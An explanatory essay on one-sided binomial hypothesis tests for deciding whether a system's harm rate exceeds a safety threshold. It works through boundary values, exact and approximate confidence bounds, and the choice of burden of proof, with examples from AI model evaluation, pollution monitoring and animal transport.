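# Testing whether a harm rate exceeds a safety threshold: one-sided tests, boundary values and the burden of proof

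## The question, the two possible errors and the two possible null hypotheses

To test a harm rate against a safety threshold, an evaluator runs a system many times, counts the runs that end badly, and must decide whether the underlying rate of bad outcomes is above or below a limit set beforehand. Inspectors of livestock transport face this problem, as do agencies that monitor rivers or clear former nuclear sites. Companies and regulators now face it when they decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release. The theory dates from the 1930s, and its arithmetic is mostly uncontroversial. People disagree about which answer should stand when the count is inconclusive, as it is for a surprisingly wide range of counts.

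### Trials, harms and the threshold

A trial is one run of the system under fixed conditions. For example, it could be one prompt to a language model and the model's answer, or one sheep loaded onto a ship. A scoring rule classifies the outcome as harmful or harmless. The harm rate, p, is the probability that a single trial ends in a harmful outcome. The threshold, p0, is the highest harm rate that is acceptable under the decision rule. The evaluator cannot observe p directly and must infer it from k, the number of harmful outcomes in n trials.

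Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the harm rate p an evaluator observes depends on the evaluation as well as the model. The evaluation includes the procedure for drawing out bad behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model (roughly, who is supposed to be attacking and what they want) and the method of sampling trials. Changing any of these can change p for the same model. For example, a stricter judge that flags borderline answers will produce a higher p. The threshold in a claim such as "the harm rate is under 1%" is therefore meaningful only when the claim specifies the model and these four conditions.

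If the trials are independent and all share the same p, the count follows the binomial distribution:

P(exactly k harms) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials are harmful. Adding up these terms gives the probability of "16 or more harms" or "4 or fewer harms" at any assumed harm rate, and the tests use only these probabilities.

A hypothesis test lets the evaluator choose at least one of the two error rates, which simply comparing the observed share, k/n, with the threshold does not. Many US states have used the simple comparison for water pollution. Anthony and McConaghie (2017), in *Integrated Reporting Improvements*, a white paper for Oregon's environmental regulator, describe the usual rule, under which a river counts as impaired if more than a fixed share of its samples, most commonly 10%, exceed the pollution limit. They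 object that the chance of a wrong verdict then depends on how many samples were taken. The same problem arises with a 1% harm threshold. A system whose true rate is exactly 1%, and therefore acceptable, will show more than 1% in a run of 1,000 trials about 42% of the time. A system with a true rate of 1.5% will show 1% or less about 12% of the time in 1,000 trials, and 56% of the time in 100.

### Two ways to be wrong

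The evaluator can declare an acceptable system unacceptable, which is a false alarm, or declare an unacceptable system acceptable, which is a false clearance. The evaluator cannot rule out both errors with a finite number of trials.

The standard treatment of this problem comes from Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They wanted a rule of behaviour whose users would not go wrong too often in the long run, rather than a way to learn whether any particular hypothesis is true. They compared the choice to Laplace's problem of how many votes in a court of judges should be enough to convict, which depends on whether the penalty is death or a fine and on how dangerous released criminals are. They thought mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but that striking the balance "must be left to the investigator".

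In their framework, the null hypothesis is the claim we keep unless the data count strongly against it, and the alternative is the claim we adopt if we reject the null. A simple hypothesis fixes the probability of every possible result, as "p is exactly 1%" does. A composite hypothesis covers many simple ones, as "p is at or below 1%" covers every rate from 0 to 1%. Rejecting a true null is a type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a type II error.

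The level of a test is the highest permitted chance of a type I error, which the evaluator fixes before seeing any data, conventionally at 5%. The size is the largest chance of a type I error that the test actually has. Many manuals use the two words interchangeably, which matters little for continuous measurements, but with counts the level and size can differ, as the example below shows. Power is the chance that the test rejects the null when a stated alternative rate is true.

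The p-value (unrelated to the harm rate p) is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null and every other assumption behind the calculation are true. For a composite null, it is computed at the threshold, where the null is hardest to reject. *How many to sample?* (Hampton, MacKenzie and Forsyth, 2019) gives an example from animal welfare. Of 9,540 sheep on board ship, 167 died, or about 1.8%, against a standard of 2%. If the true death rate had been 2%, there would have been a 4.2% chance of 167 or fewer deaths, so the p-value is 0.042 and a test at the 5% level just rejects the hypothesis that the rate was 2% or more.

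### One count, two tests

Hampton and colleagues had to choose which side of the standard to call the null, and they chose "the rate is too high". They could have chosen the opposite. A threshold cuts the possible harm rates into two groups, and either group can play the part of the null:

- A test for excess has the null "p is at or below p0". Rejecting it shows that the rate is too high.
- A test for clearance has the null "p is at or above p0". Rejecting it shows that the rate is low enough.

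A test for excess and a test for clearance use the same data and the same binomial formula, but a type I error is a false alarm in the first and a false clearance in the second. The significance level caps only the type I error rate, so the choice of null determines which mistake has a guaranteed limit. The probability of the other mistake depends on the test's power, and so on how many trials the evaluator can run.

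EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026), which the US Environmental Protection Agency issues jointly with other federal agencies, names both choices of null hypothesis. In Scenario A the null hypothesis is that a site exceeds the limit for release, and in Scenario B it is that the site does not. A type I error therefore means releasing a contaminated site under Scenario A and holding back a clean one under Scenario B. Readers of a survey plan that lists "type I error rate: 5%" need to know the scenario to tell which error the 5% refers to.

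Work on AI evaluation tends to favour the test for clearance. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask when k successes in n trials allow an evaluator to conclude that the rate is below p0. They count a "success" when the model manages to do something dangerous, which is a harm in the sense used here. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), a paper on how well models withstand small changes to their inputs, includes an example where the null hypothesis is that a probability is above 1%.

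Some institutions use both tests at a single threshold. For conventional pollutants, the State of Oregon proposed adding a water body to its list of impaired waters only after rejecting the null hypothesis that no more than 10% of samples exceed the limit, and removing it only after rejecting the null hypothesis that more than 10% do. If a river's samples are not enough to reject either hypothesis, the river keeps its current status, so two rivers with identical samples can have different legal status because only one was already on the list.

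### The example: 1,000 trials against a threshold of 1%

In a test with a harm threshold of 1%, 1,000 trials and a significance level of 5%, a system exactly at the threshold produces 10 harms on average, but the count varies considerably from run to run.

To test for excess, the evaluator finds the smallest count that a system with a 1% harm rate would reach or exceed at most 5% of the time. By exact binomial calculation, the chance of 15 or more harms is 8.2% and the chance of 16 or more is 4.8%, so the evaluator concludes that the rate is too high if there are 16 or more harms. That many harms would be even less likely at any rate below 1%, so the calculation at 1% is enough for the whole null hypothesis.

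In the test for clearance, the evaluator checks whether the number of harms is too low to be likely at a true rate of 1%. At that rate, 5 or fewer harms occur 6.6% of the time and 4 or fewer occur 2.9% of the time. The evaluator declares the rate low enough if there are 4 or fewer harms.

Both tests have a level of 5%, but the test for excess has a size of 4.8% and the test for clearance has a size of 2.9%. The sizes differ from the level because harms are counted in whole numbers, so no cut-off gives an error rate of exactly 5%. A test whose actual error rate is below the permitted rate is conservative, meaning that it favours its null hypothesis. Here the test for clearance is noticeably more conservative than the test for excess.

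That leaves the counts from 5 to 15, where neither test rejects anything. The range is wide, and systems land in it often:

| True harm rate | 0–4 harms: shown low enough | 5–15 harms: neither shown | 16 or more harms: shown too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 44% | 56% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 92.3% | 4.8% |
| 1.5% | 0.08% | 57% | 43% |
| 2% | under 0.01% | 15% | 85% |

The table gives the power of each test. If the true rate is 2%, double the threshold, the test for excess detects the excess 85% of the time. If the true rate is half the threshold, the test for clearance clears the system only 44% of the time, so a developer who wants a reliable chance of proving that such a system is acceptable needs more than 1,000 trials. This is a realistic case to plan for, since *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing safety-related AI, also assumes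 a true failure rate of about half the threshold in its sample-size calculation.

Now suppose that the count is 9, and that evaluators act on the null hypothesis unless the test rejects it. An evaluator who tests for excess fails to reject "at or below 1%" and releases the system, while one who tests for clearance fails to reject "at or above 1%" and withholds it. Both have seen the same 9 harms and calculated correctly, so their decisions differ only because they chose different null hypotheses.

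### Failing to reject is not showing

Failing to reject the hypothesis that the rate is at or below p0 does not show that the hypothesis is true. This is the most important point about these tests and probably the easiest to forget.

Suppose an evaluator runs only the test for excess, and 12 of the 1,000 trials end in harm. The p-value is about 0.30, well above 0.05, so the evaluator does not reject the null. But the data fit a true rate of 1.2%, the observed rate, better than any rate the null contains. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a large p-value means the data would not be unusual if the hypothesis and the other assumptions were true, but they would not be unusual under many other hypotheses either. Here, twelve harms would be unremarkable at a true rate of either 0.9% or 1.5%.

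The problem is worse with fewer trials. With 20 trials, the test for excess rejects its null hypothesis only if at least two harms occur. A system with a true harm rate of 5%, five times the threshold, produces fewer than two about 74% of the time. If each of those results counts as proof of safety, a dangerous system is most likely to pass when it is tested very little.

Even a count of zero means little without the threshold and the number of trials. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for AI evaluation, reports a check in which none of 20 components triggered a false admission, against a tolerance of 20%. This demonstrates that the rate is below the tolerance, because a true rate of 20% would produce no false admissions in 20 components only about 1% of the time. The 95% upper limit on the rate is 13.9%. The same result would be nearly worthless against a threshold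 of 1%, because a system with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce it 82% of the time.

Likewise, failing the test for clearance does not show that the rate is above 1%. Five harms in 1,000 trials fail the test, but a system with a true rate of 0.5% would fail it more than half the time.

Trained people often get this wrong. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, estimates that around half of scientific papers report a non-significant result as if it showed no effect. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misreadings of tests in every group, including statisticians and teachers of methodology. The reviewers acknowledge that some of those studies asked confusing questions, so the exact error rates deserve little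 weight, but confusing questions are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Part of the trouble is that textbooks speak of "accepting" the null hypothesis. Neyman and Pearson described a test as a rule for rejecting a hypothesis in some cases and, in all others, "accepting it or remaining in doubt". According to *Statistical significance and its critics*, Neyman used "acceptance" only as shorthand for not rejecting. An evaluator with 9 harms is entitled to remain in doubt, but someone still has to decide whether to release the system.

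There are four main views about what to do then. One is to presume the rate acceptable until the count shows that it is too high, so a system with 9 harms passes. Another is to presume the rate unacceptable until the count shows that it is low enough, as EPA does for most questions of health and regulatory compliance. People who dislike both presumptions would put a number on how bad a false alarm and a false clearance would each be, and use the two numbers to set the cut-off. Finally, some people doubt that counting can settle the matter for very rare harms, where Kaur calculates that no passive benchmark of feasible size could supply the evidence.

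## Why the boundary value is enough, and how much slack each bound adds

The calculations for both tests in the running example used a harm rate of exactly 1%, but the system could have any rate in the null hypothesis. The 5% limit on the error has to hold at all of these rates, and a short proof shows that it does.

### One set of random numbers for every harm rate

Suppose each of the n trials gets a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the trial counts as a harm when its number falls below p. Each trial then ends in harm with probability p, independently of the others, so the count k follows the binomial distribution.

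Now keep the same random numbers and raise p. A trial whose number is 0.007 is harmless when p is 0.5% and becomes a harm when p is 1%. No trial ever switches from harmful to harmless, so raising p can only raise the count or leave it alone. If the count reaches 16 at the lower rate, it also reaches 16 at the higher one. So for any cut-off c:

P(k ≥ c when the rate is p) ≤ P(k ≥ c when the rate is p0), for every p ≤ p0

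The chance of a false alarm is therefore largest at p0, so an evaluator who keeps it to at most 5% there also keeps it to at most 5% at every other rate in the null hypothesis. With 1,000 trials and a cut-off of 16 harms, the chance of a false alarm is 0.8% when the true rate is 0.8%, about 2% when it is 0.9%, and 4.8% when it is 1%.

The same argument explains why a single binomial sum gives the p-value. The lecture notes *Most Powerful Tests, Size of Union-Intersection and Intersection-Union Tests, p-Values* (2020) define the p-value for a composite null as the largest probability, over every rate in the null, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Without the argument, an evaluator would have to search all those rates for the largest probability.

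The same random numbers work when trials have different harm rates. If each prompt has its own rate and every one of those rates is at or below p0, the count can be no higher than it would be with p0 throughout. (If only the average rate is at or below p0, this argument is no longer enough.)

The same argument works in reverse for the clearance test. Lowering p can only lower the count, so among all rates at or above p0, a count of 4 or fewer is most likely at p0 itself. Counting harmless trials instead of harmful ones leads to the same result, because it replaces p with 1 − p and p0 with 1 − p0, which turns "at or above" into "at or below". *Performative Risk Control* (2025), a paper on models whose predictions change the population they predict, uses this substitution to get a lower limit on a risk from a formula written for upper limits. *Extensions on the Likelihood Ratio*, a set of course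 slides, gives an example in the clearance direction, where 20 of 36 beehives survive a winter and the null hypothesis is that the survival rate is at or above 70%. The chance of 20 or fewer survivors at exactly 70% is 4.7%, so a test at the 5% level rejects the null.

Calibrating at p0 makes the test stricter than necessary for systems well inside the null. Ochieng, Hoang and Dickhaus (2023), in *Multiple testing of composite null hypotheses for discrete data using randomized p-values*, call the boundary the "least favorable" case and treat this extra strictness as a source of conservativeness separate from the use of whole-number counts. The extra strictness matters to them because they want to test thousands of hypotheses together and estimate how many are true. An evaluator with one system and one threshold has little reason to mind that the test almost never wrongly flags a very safe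 system.

### Why a cut-off on the count is the best rule

The argument so far assumes that the evaluator rejects the null when the count passes a cut-off. There are other possible rules. An evaluator could look at the order in which harms occurred, or give more weight to later trials. The case for the plain cut-off rests on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are at one harm rate than at another. For two rates p1 < p2, it is:

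(p2/p1)^k × ((1 − p2)/(1 − p1))^(n − k)

When p1 is 1% and p2 is 2%, each harm multiplies the ratio by 2 and each harmless trial multiplies it by about 0.99. The order of the harms doesn't affect the ratio, but every additional harm raises it. Statisticians say that a family of distributions with this property has a monotone likelihood ratio.

Neyman and Pearson proved that when both hypotheses are simple, the most powerful test of a given size rejects the null when the likelihood ratio is large enough. Here the ratio rises with the count, so the test rejects when the count is large enough. The cut-off depends only on p0 and the permitted error, not on p2. The most powerful test of 1% against 2% is therefore also the most powerful test of 1% against 1.1% or 20%, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess how bad the system might be.

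The Karlin–Rubin theorem combines this with the reduction to p0. If the likelihood ratio is monotone, the cut-off test is uniformly most powerful, meaning that no other test with the same limit on false alarms has a better chance of detecting the excess at any rate above p0. UW-Madison's *Neyman-Pearson lemma and monotone likelihood ratio* (2019) adds that, among all tests with the same chance of a false alarm at p0, the cut-off test also has the smallest chance of one at every rate below p0, which matters to developers. Reversing the inequalities gives the same results for clearance.

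If the trials are independent and share one harm rate, the theorem settles how to use the count. Neither a regulator who wants a more sensitive test nor a developer who wants a gentler one can get it by choosing another statistic without changing the permitted error. But the theorem applies to either null hypothesis, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

Having a single best test also depends on the question being one-sided. Suppose the evaluator asks whether the rate differs from 1% in either direction. The best test against higher rates rejects when the count is large, and the best test against lower rates rejects when it is small, so no single test can be best against both. *Most Powerful Tests, Size of Union-Intersection and Intersection-Union Tests, p-Values* proves this for the mean of a normal distribution, and the same reasoning applies to counts.

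A rejection by the most powerful test is not necessarily strong evidence. For example, 16 harms in 1,000 trials are just enough to reject, but that count is only about three times as probable at a rate of 2% as at a rate of 1%.

### What whole numbers cost

The uniformly most powerful test at the 5% level should have a size of exactly 5%, but no cut-off in the running example gives that size. The theorem uses a randomised test to raise the size from 4.8% to 5%. The evaluator rejects the null if there are 16 or more harms, and if there are exactly 15, draws a random number to reject it with a probability of 6.2%. The chance of a false alarm at p0 is then exactly 5%.

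The gap is bigger for clearance, where the ordinary test has a size of only 2.9%. The randomised version clears every system with 4 or fewer harms and clears a system with 5 harms 57% of the time. Its power against a true rate of 0.5% is 54%, compared with 44% for the ordinary test. This gain is equivalent to running many more trials, but two developers with identical results could get opposite verdicts, which a regulator would probably struggle to defend in court.

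Ochieng and colleagues cite a proof that, without randomisation, the power of the best binomial test does not always rise with the number of trials. In the running example, the test for excess still needs 16 harms with 1,006 trials, and it detects a true rate of 2% about 85% of the time. With 1,007 trials, 16 or more harms would occur slightly more than 5% of the time at p0, so the cut-off moves to 17 and the power drops to 79%. An evaluator who can choose n should check for these drops in power before starting.

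### From tests to confidence bounds

A test gives a yes or no answer at one threshold. An evaluator can learn more from the same count by checking which thresholds the test would reject.

Running the test for excess at every possible threshold gives a lower confidence bound on the harm rate. With 16 harms in 1,000 trials, the test rejects "the rate is at or below 0.5%" but not "the rate is at or below 2%". The lower bound is the point between these thresholds where rejection stops. It lies above the true rate only if the test wrongly rejects at the true rate, which happens at most 5% of the time. Running the test for clearance at every threshold gives an upper bound in the same way. Clopper and Pearson published this construction in 1934, and people often call the bounds "exact" because they come from the binomial distribution rather than an approximation to it.

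The random numbers from the first proof also give a formula. The count is at least k whenever the k-th smallest of the n random numbers falls below p. The k-th smallest of n such numbers follows a known distribution, the beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. Setting the relevant probabilities to 5% gives:

Lower bound = the 5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

Upper bound = the 95% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

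The lower bound is 0 when there are no harms, and the upper bound is 1 when every trial is harmful. Any statistics package has the beta quantile function, so each bound takes one line of code.

Comparing a bound with p0 is the same as running the test. In the running example, 15 harms give a lower bound of 0.93% and 16 give 1.01%, so the lower bound passes 1% at the count where the test for excess first rejects. Five harms give an upper bound of 1.05% and 4 give 0.91%, so the upper bound falls below 1% at the count where the test for clearance rejects. For 9 harms, the count on which two evaluators reached opposite decisions, the lower bound is 0.47% and the upper bound is 1.57%. Publishing both bounds is more informative than publishing either verdict, because readers who prefer a different threshold can apply it themselves.

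Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, use the upper bound this way to limit wrong answers from language models. Their system answers a question only when the model's estimated uncertainty is low enough. To set the uncertainty cut-off, they try different values on questions with known answers, compute the exact upper bound on the error rate among the questions each value lets through, and keep the most permissive value whose bound is within the allowed risk. Comparing the bound with the allowed risk is a test for clearance, although they present it as a confidence bound.

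A one-sided test at the 5% level corresponds to a two-sided 90% interval. If software reports a two-sided 95% interval instead, comparing one end of it with the threshold is a test at the 2.5% level, because the interval leaves out 2.5% on each side. In the running example, this moves the cut-offs to 18 harms for excess and 3 for clearance. The result is still valid, but the test is probably stricter than the evaluator intended.

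### Chernoff, Hoeffding and Hoeffding–Bentkus

Much of the machine-learning literature replaces the exact binomial sum with an upper bound. The resulting p-value is never smaller than the exact one, so the cap on the error still holds.

The Chernoff bound starts from the fact that a non-negative quantity exceeds x with probability at most its average divided by x. Apply this to e^(tk) for some positive t. The average of e^(tk) at the rate p0 is (1 − p0 + p0·e^t)^n, so:

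P(k ≥ c) ≤ (1 − p0 + p0·e^t)^n / e^(tc)

This holds for every positive t, so we can pick the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. Write a for the observed share, c/n. When a is above p0, the result is:

P(k ≥ c) ≤ exp(−n × D(a, p0)), where D(a, p0) = a ln(a/p0) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p0))

D is the relative entropy, which measures how far a harm rate of a is from one of p0. The same expression bounds P(k ≤ c) when a is below p0.

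Hoeffding's inequality is simpler and looser. D(a, p0) is never smaller than 2(a − p0)², and substituting this gives:

P(k ≥ c) ≤ exp(−2n(a − p0)²)

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a widely used tutorial, offers the clearance version of this formula as the easiest way to get a valid p-value, and notes that stronger ones exist. The formula is a very poor choice for rare harms because it allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, 0.25, which occurs at a rate of 50%. At a rate of 1%, the variance is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. For 16 harms in 1,000 trials, tested against that 1% rate, the exact p-value is 0.048, the Chernoff bound gives 0.21 and Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.93.

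The case for inequalities is stronger when the scores are graded. An evaluator might score each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as harmful as possible) and set a threshold for the average score. The binomial distribution then no longer applies, and the average does not determine the distribution of the scores, so no single calculation at p0 gives the exact worst case. The Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds still hold because, for scores between 0 and 1 with a given average, the average of e^(tk) is largest when every score is either 0 or 1.

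Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, use a sharper p-value for this situation. Their method searches for settings of a prediction system that keep some average loss under a limit, and for each setting it tests the null hypothesis that the loss is above the limit. In the notation used here, with R for the average score, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is the smaller of two numbers:

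1. exp(−n × D(R, p0)), with R replaced by p0 if it is larger
2. e × P(a binomial count with n trials and rate p0 is at most nR, rounded up)

The first is the Chernoff bound. The second is the exact binomial p-value multiplied by e, about 2.72, so that the bound also holds for graded scores.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers score 0.3 each and the rest score 0. The total is 3, so the first number is 0.033 and the second is 0.027. The p-value is 0.027, and the evaluator can conclude that the average severity is below 1%. If the scorer had marked the same 10 answers as harmful instead of grading them, the evaluator could not have concluded that the harm rate is below 1%. But average severity can be below 1% even when the harm rate is well above 1%, if most of the harms are mild, so a developer who switches to graded scores also needs a new argument for the threshold.

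For yes-or-no outcomes, all of these bounds compete directly with the exact test. With 1,000 trials, a threshold of 1% and a level of 5%, they compare as follows:

| Method | Fewest harms that show excess | Most harms that still show clearance | Chance of detecting a 2% system | Chance of clearing a 0.5% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 16 | 4 | 85% | 44% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 18 | 3 | 71% | 26% |
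| Chernoff | 19 | 3 | 62% | 26% |
| Hoeffding | 49 | none | under 0.01% | 0% |

The Chernoff and Hoeffding–Bentkus bounds allow a few fewer harms than the exact test does for showing clearance. Hoeffding's inequality makes the experiment nearly useless, since even zero harms in 1,000 trials give a p-value of 0.82. With no harms, it would need 14,979 trials to show clearance, while the exact test needs 299. The Chernoff bound has no slack when there are zero harms, because it reduces to (1 − p0)^n, the exact probability.

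### Who gains from a loose bound

A loose bound makes p-values larger and rejections rarer, so the test becomes more conservative. Whether a conservative test is also cautious about safety depends on which null hypothesis the evaluator chose.

In a test for excess, the null hypothesis is that the system is acceptable, so slack in the bound favors the developer. If a system's true harm rate is 3%, three times the threshold, an evaluator using the exact test will find a significant excess more than 99% of the time. An evaluator using Hoeffding's inequality needs to observe at least 49 harms, which happens less than 0.1% of the time. The developer could then truthfully report that a rigorous test with a guaranteed error rate found no significant excess.

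In a test for clearance, the null hypothesis is that the system is unacceptable. If we use the same inequality, no result from 1,000 trials would let us reject that hypothesis, so even a system that never does harm would not be released.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate for clearing AI systems. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability, and a statistical tool would then compute an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. The tool averages robustness scores over a random sample of inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of that average. The slack in this bound means the developer must either run more tests or build a safer system than the threshold requires. This is better for safety than slack in the other direction, but it is still wasteful. The exact binomial test is unavailable because the scores are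 graded, but the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound could replace Hoeffding's inequality and would require far fewer samples at low failure rates.

The two tests also give the developer different incentives. A loose bound makes clearance harder to show, so in a test for clearance the developer has good reason to look for a sharper one. In a test for excess, a loose bound benefits the developer, so the evaluator has to notice the problem. Readers of a report that a system "did not significantly exceed" a limit should ask how many harms would have counted as an excess. If the answer is 49 out of 1,000 for a limit of 1%, the finding is very weak evidence that the system is within the limit.

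### Exact or approximate

Many statisticians think that even the exact bounds are too loose. Because counts are whole numbers, the Clopper–Pearson interval usually contains the true rate more often than its stated 95%. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) reports how often different 95% intervals contain the true rate, averaged over all true rates from 0 to 100%. The Clopper–Pearson interval contained it 96.5% of the time with 100 trials and 98.0% with 15. For Wilson's interval, which uses a normal approximation with the variance calculated at the hypothesised rate, the figures were 95.1% and 95.3%. For the textbook Wald interval, which is the observed share plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error, they were only 92.2% and 81.9%.

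Nobody in this dispute defends the Wald interval. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed that its coverage (how often it contains the true rate) is erratic even in large samples. When the true rate is 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and then falls to 79.2% at 592. If no harms are observed, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only a harm rate of zero, even after a single trial.

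Statisticians still disagree about whether "95%" should mean a guaranteed minimum or an average. Agresti and Coull argue that most users take it to describe average performance over many problems, and that for most purposes an interval whose coverage is usually close to 95% is better than one whose coverage is always at least 95% but often 98% or 99%. Brown and colleagues agree, and call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on a strict guarantee. For 40 trials or fewer, they recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one based on the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting distribution for an unknown probability. For larger samples, they recommend a simplified version of Wilson's interval.

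The statisticians who commented on their article disagreed. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta thought it clearly better to cover the true rate too often than too rarely, and cited newer exact intervals that are shorter than Clopper–Pearson's. Brown and colleagues replied that these newer intervals were still as much as 8% to 10% longer than the ones they recommended. They also argued that statistical models are only approximately true, so a strict coverage guarantee is partly an illusion.

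According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), practitioners still widely used exact intervals despite criticism from methodologists. They have a good case for doing so with harm thresholds, for two reasons that the general debate tends to overlook.

Average coverage over all rates from 0 to 100% is a poor guide to coverage at harm rates near 1%. Agresti and Coull acknowledge that Wilson's interval has narrow regions of poor coverage close to 0 and 1. With 100 trials, its coverage falls to 83.8% when the true rate is 0.2%. They consider this tolerable because coverage drops below 90% for only 0.2% of the possible rates, but an evaluator of rare harms may well be working in that region.

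A threshold test uses only one end of the interval. In their reply to the comments, Brown and colleagues explain that Wilson's interval errs in opposite directions at its two ends, so the errors roughly cancel only when both ends count. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) adds that one-sided bounds are harder to approximate because the distribution of the observed share is skewed. With 20 trials and a threshold of 1%, a single harm is enough to put the one-sided Wilson lower bound above the threshold, and a system exactly at the threshold produces at least one harm 18% of the time.

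The shorter exact intervals do not help here either. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, explain that these intervals are shorter because they invert one two-sided test instead of two one-sided tests. An evaluator who needs only an upper bound, or only a lower one, inverts a single one-sided test, so this improvement does not apply.

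Mid-p is a compromise between exact and approximate methods. It adds half the probability of the observed result to the full probability of more extreme results. As Ochieng and colleagues recount, it grew out of the randomised test. That test draws a random number that averages one half, and mid-p uses one half every time instead. The same data therefore always give the same verdict, but the error rate can exceed its limit. With 5 harms in the running example, the mid-p value for clearance is 0.047, so the evaluator clears the system, and the real chance of a false clearance at the threshold rises to 6.6%.

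In AI evaluation, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using Wald-type intervals for language-model benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They simulated 80,000 benchmark results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, and found that with 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald-type intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and they consider Clopper–Pearson too wide in practice.

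Their criticism of the usual error bars is right, but their advice does not carry over to harm thresholds. They drew the true accuracies uniformly from 0 to 100%, so only about 1 in 100 of their simulated models would have had an error rate below 1%. A few hundred trials is also the wrong cutoff for rare harms, because the expected number of harms is what matters. The sudden drop that Brown and colleagues found at 592 trials occurred when about three harms were expected.

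Applying each method one-sidedly to 1,000 trials and a 1% threshold gives these cut-offs and real error rates for a system exactly at the threshold:

| Method | Fewest harms that show excess | Chance of a false alarm | Most harms that still show clearance | Chance of a false clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 16 | 4.8% | 4 | 2.9% |
| Wilson | 16 | 4.8% | 4 | 2.9% |
| Mid-p, or the Jeffreys prior | 16 | 4.8% | 5 | 6.6% |
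| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 15 | 8.2% | 4 | 2.9% |
| Wald | 17 | 2.6% | 5 | 6.6% |

Wilson's method agrees with the exact test here, but the case of 20 trials showed that it doesn't always. The Bayesian method that starts with all rates equally likely puts half its prior probability on harm rates above 50%, which raises its estimates, so it finds an excess after too few harms. The Wald method favours the developer in both tests. Compared with the exact test, it requires more harms to find an excess and allows more harms when granting clearance.

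The exact test loses some power because its real error rate is usually below 5%. The randomised test recovers that power but can give different verdicts on the same data. Wilson's method and mid-p keep the error close to the stated level on average, but it can exceed that level at some harm rates. Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average over the starting distribution, which is a useful guarantee only if that distribution resembles the systems under test.

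There is a good case for using Wilson's interval for error bars on a chart of benchmark scores. But when testing against a release threshold, the 5% is a commitment to whoever would be harmed by a wrong rejection, and the developer or regulator may have to defend the result to someone who dislikes it. The exact test keeps the error rate at or below 5% if the binomial model holds, and it takes one line of code, so there is little reason to use anything else for yes-or-no harms. The best counterargument is still the reply from Brown and colleagues that the model is itself only approximate. If the trials are not independent, for example because many prompts are variations on a few templates, the true error rate could differ from 5% by far more than the gap between 4.8% and 6.6%.

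## The case for presuming the rate acceptable until shown otherwise

Some people would pass the system with 9 harms in 1,000 trials, and they have several good arguments for relying on the test for excess.

### Accusations need evidence

Declaring that a system exceeds a limit is an accusation against its developer, and we usually expect accusers to prove their case. In the appendices to MARSSIM, the radiation-survey manual, EPA quotes its own older guidance comparing the null hypothesis to a defendant in court. Courts make it hard to convict an innocent person and accept that some guilty people will go free as a result. Similarly, a test for excess gives an acceptable system at most a 5% chance of being wrongly declared over the limit, and as a result some unacceptable systems pass.

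A US appeals court reasoned this way in 1974, when a mining company was discharging asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, where people got their drinking water. The trial judge had resolved all doubts in favour of public health and ordered the company to stop. The appeals court let the discharges continue for the time being, because rules of proof bind a court and "unknowns may not be substituted for proof" of a hazard. (A year later, the same court decided that the potential threat was serious enough that the discharges had to end within a reasonable time.)

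A wrong finding of harm can also make local people suffer needlessly. Mapstone, in *Scalable Decision Rules for Environmental Impact Studies* (1995), points out that a finding of environmental damage can stop construction, close a factory or bring in fishing quotas.

The strength of these arguments depends on what happens after a finding that the rate exceeds the threshold. If the result is a fine or a recall, the comparison with a criminal court is reasonable. The comparison is weaker when a developer is asking for permission to release something new, because refusing permission doesn't accuse anybody. If the finding only triggers another 1,000 trials, a false alarm does so little harm that there is not much reason to guard against it.

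### Monitoring many acceptable systems

The argument from repeated monitoring is more practical. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 systems, of which 950 have a true harm rate of 0.5% and 50 have a rate of 2%, and runs 1,000 trials on each against a threshold of 1%. The test for excess will flag about 42 of the 50 bad systems and probably none of the good ones. The test for clearance will hold back all 50 bad systems, but also about 530 good ones, because it clears a system with a rate of 0.5% only 44% of the time. If the regulator investigates every system that fails the test for clearance, more than 90% of the investigations will be of good systems.

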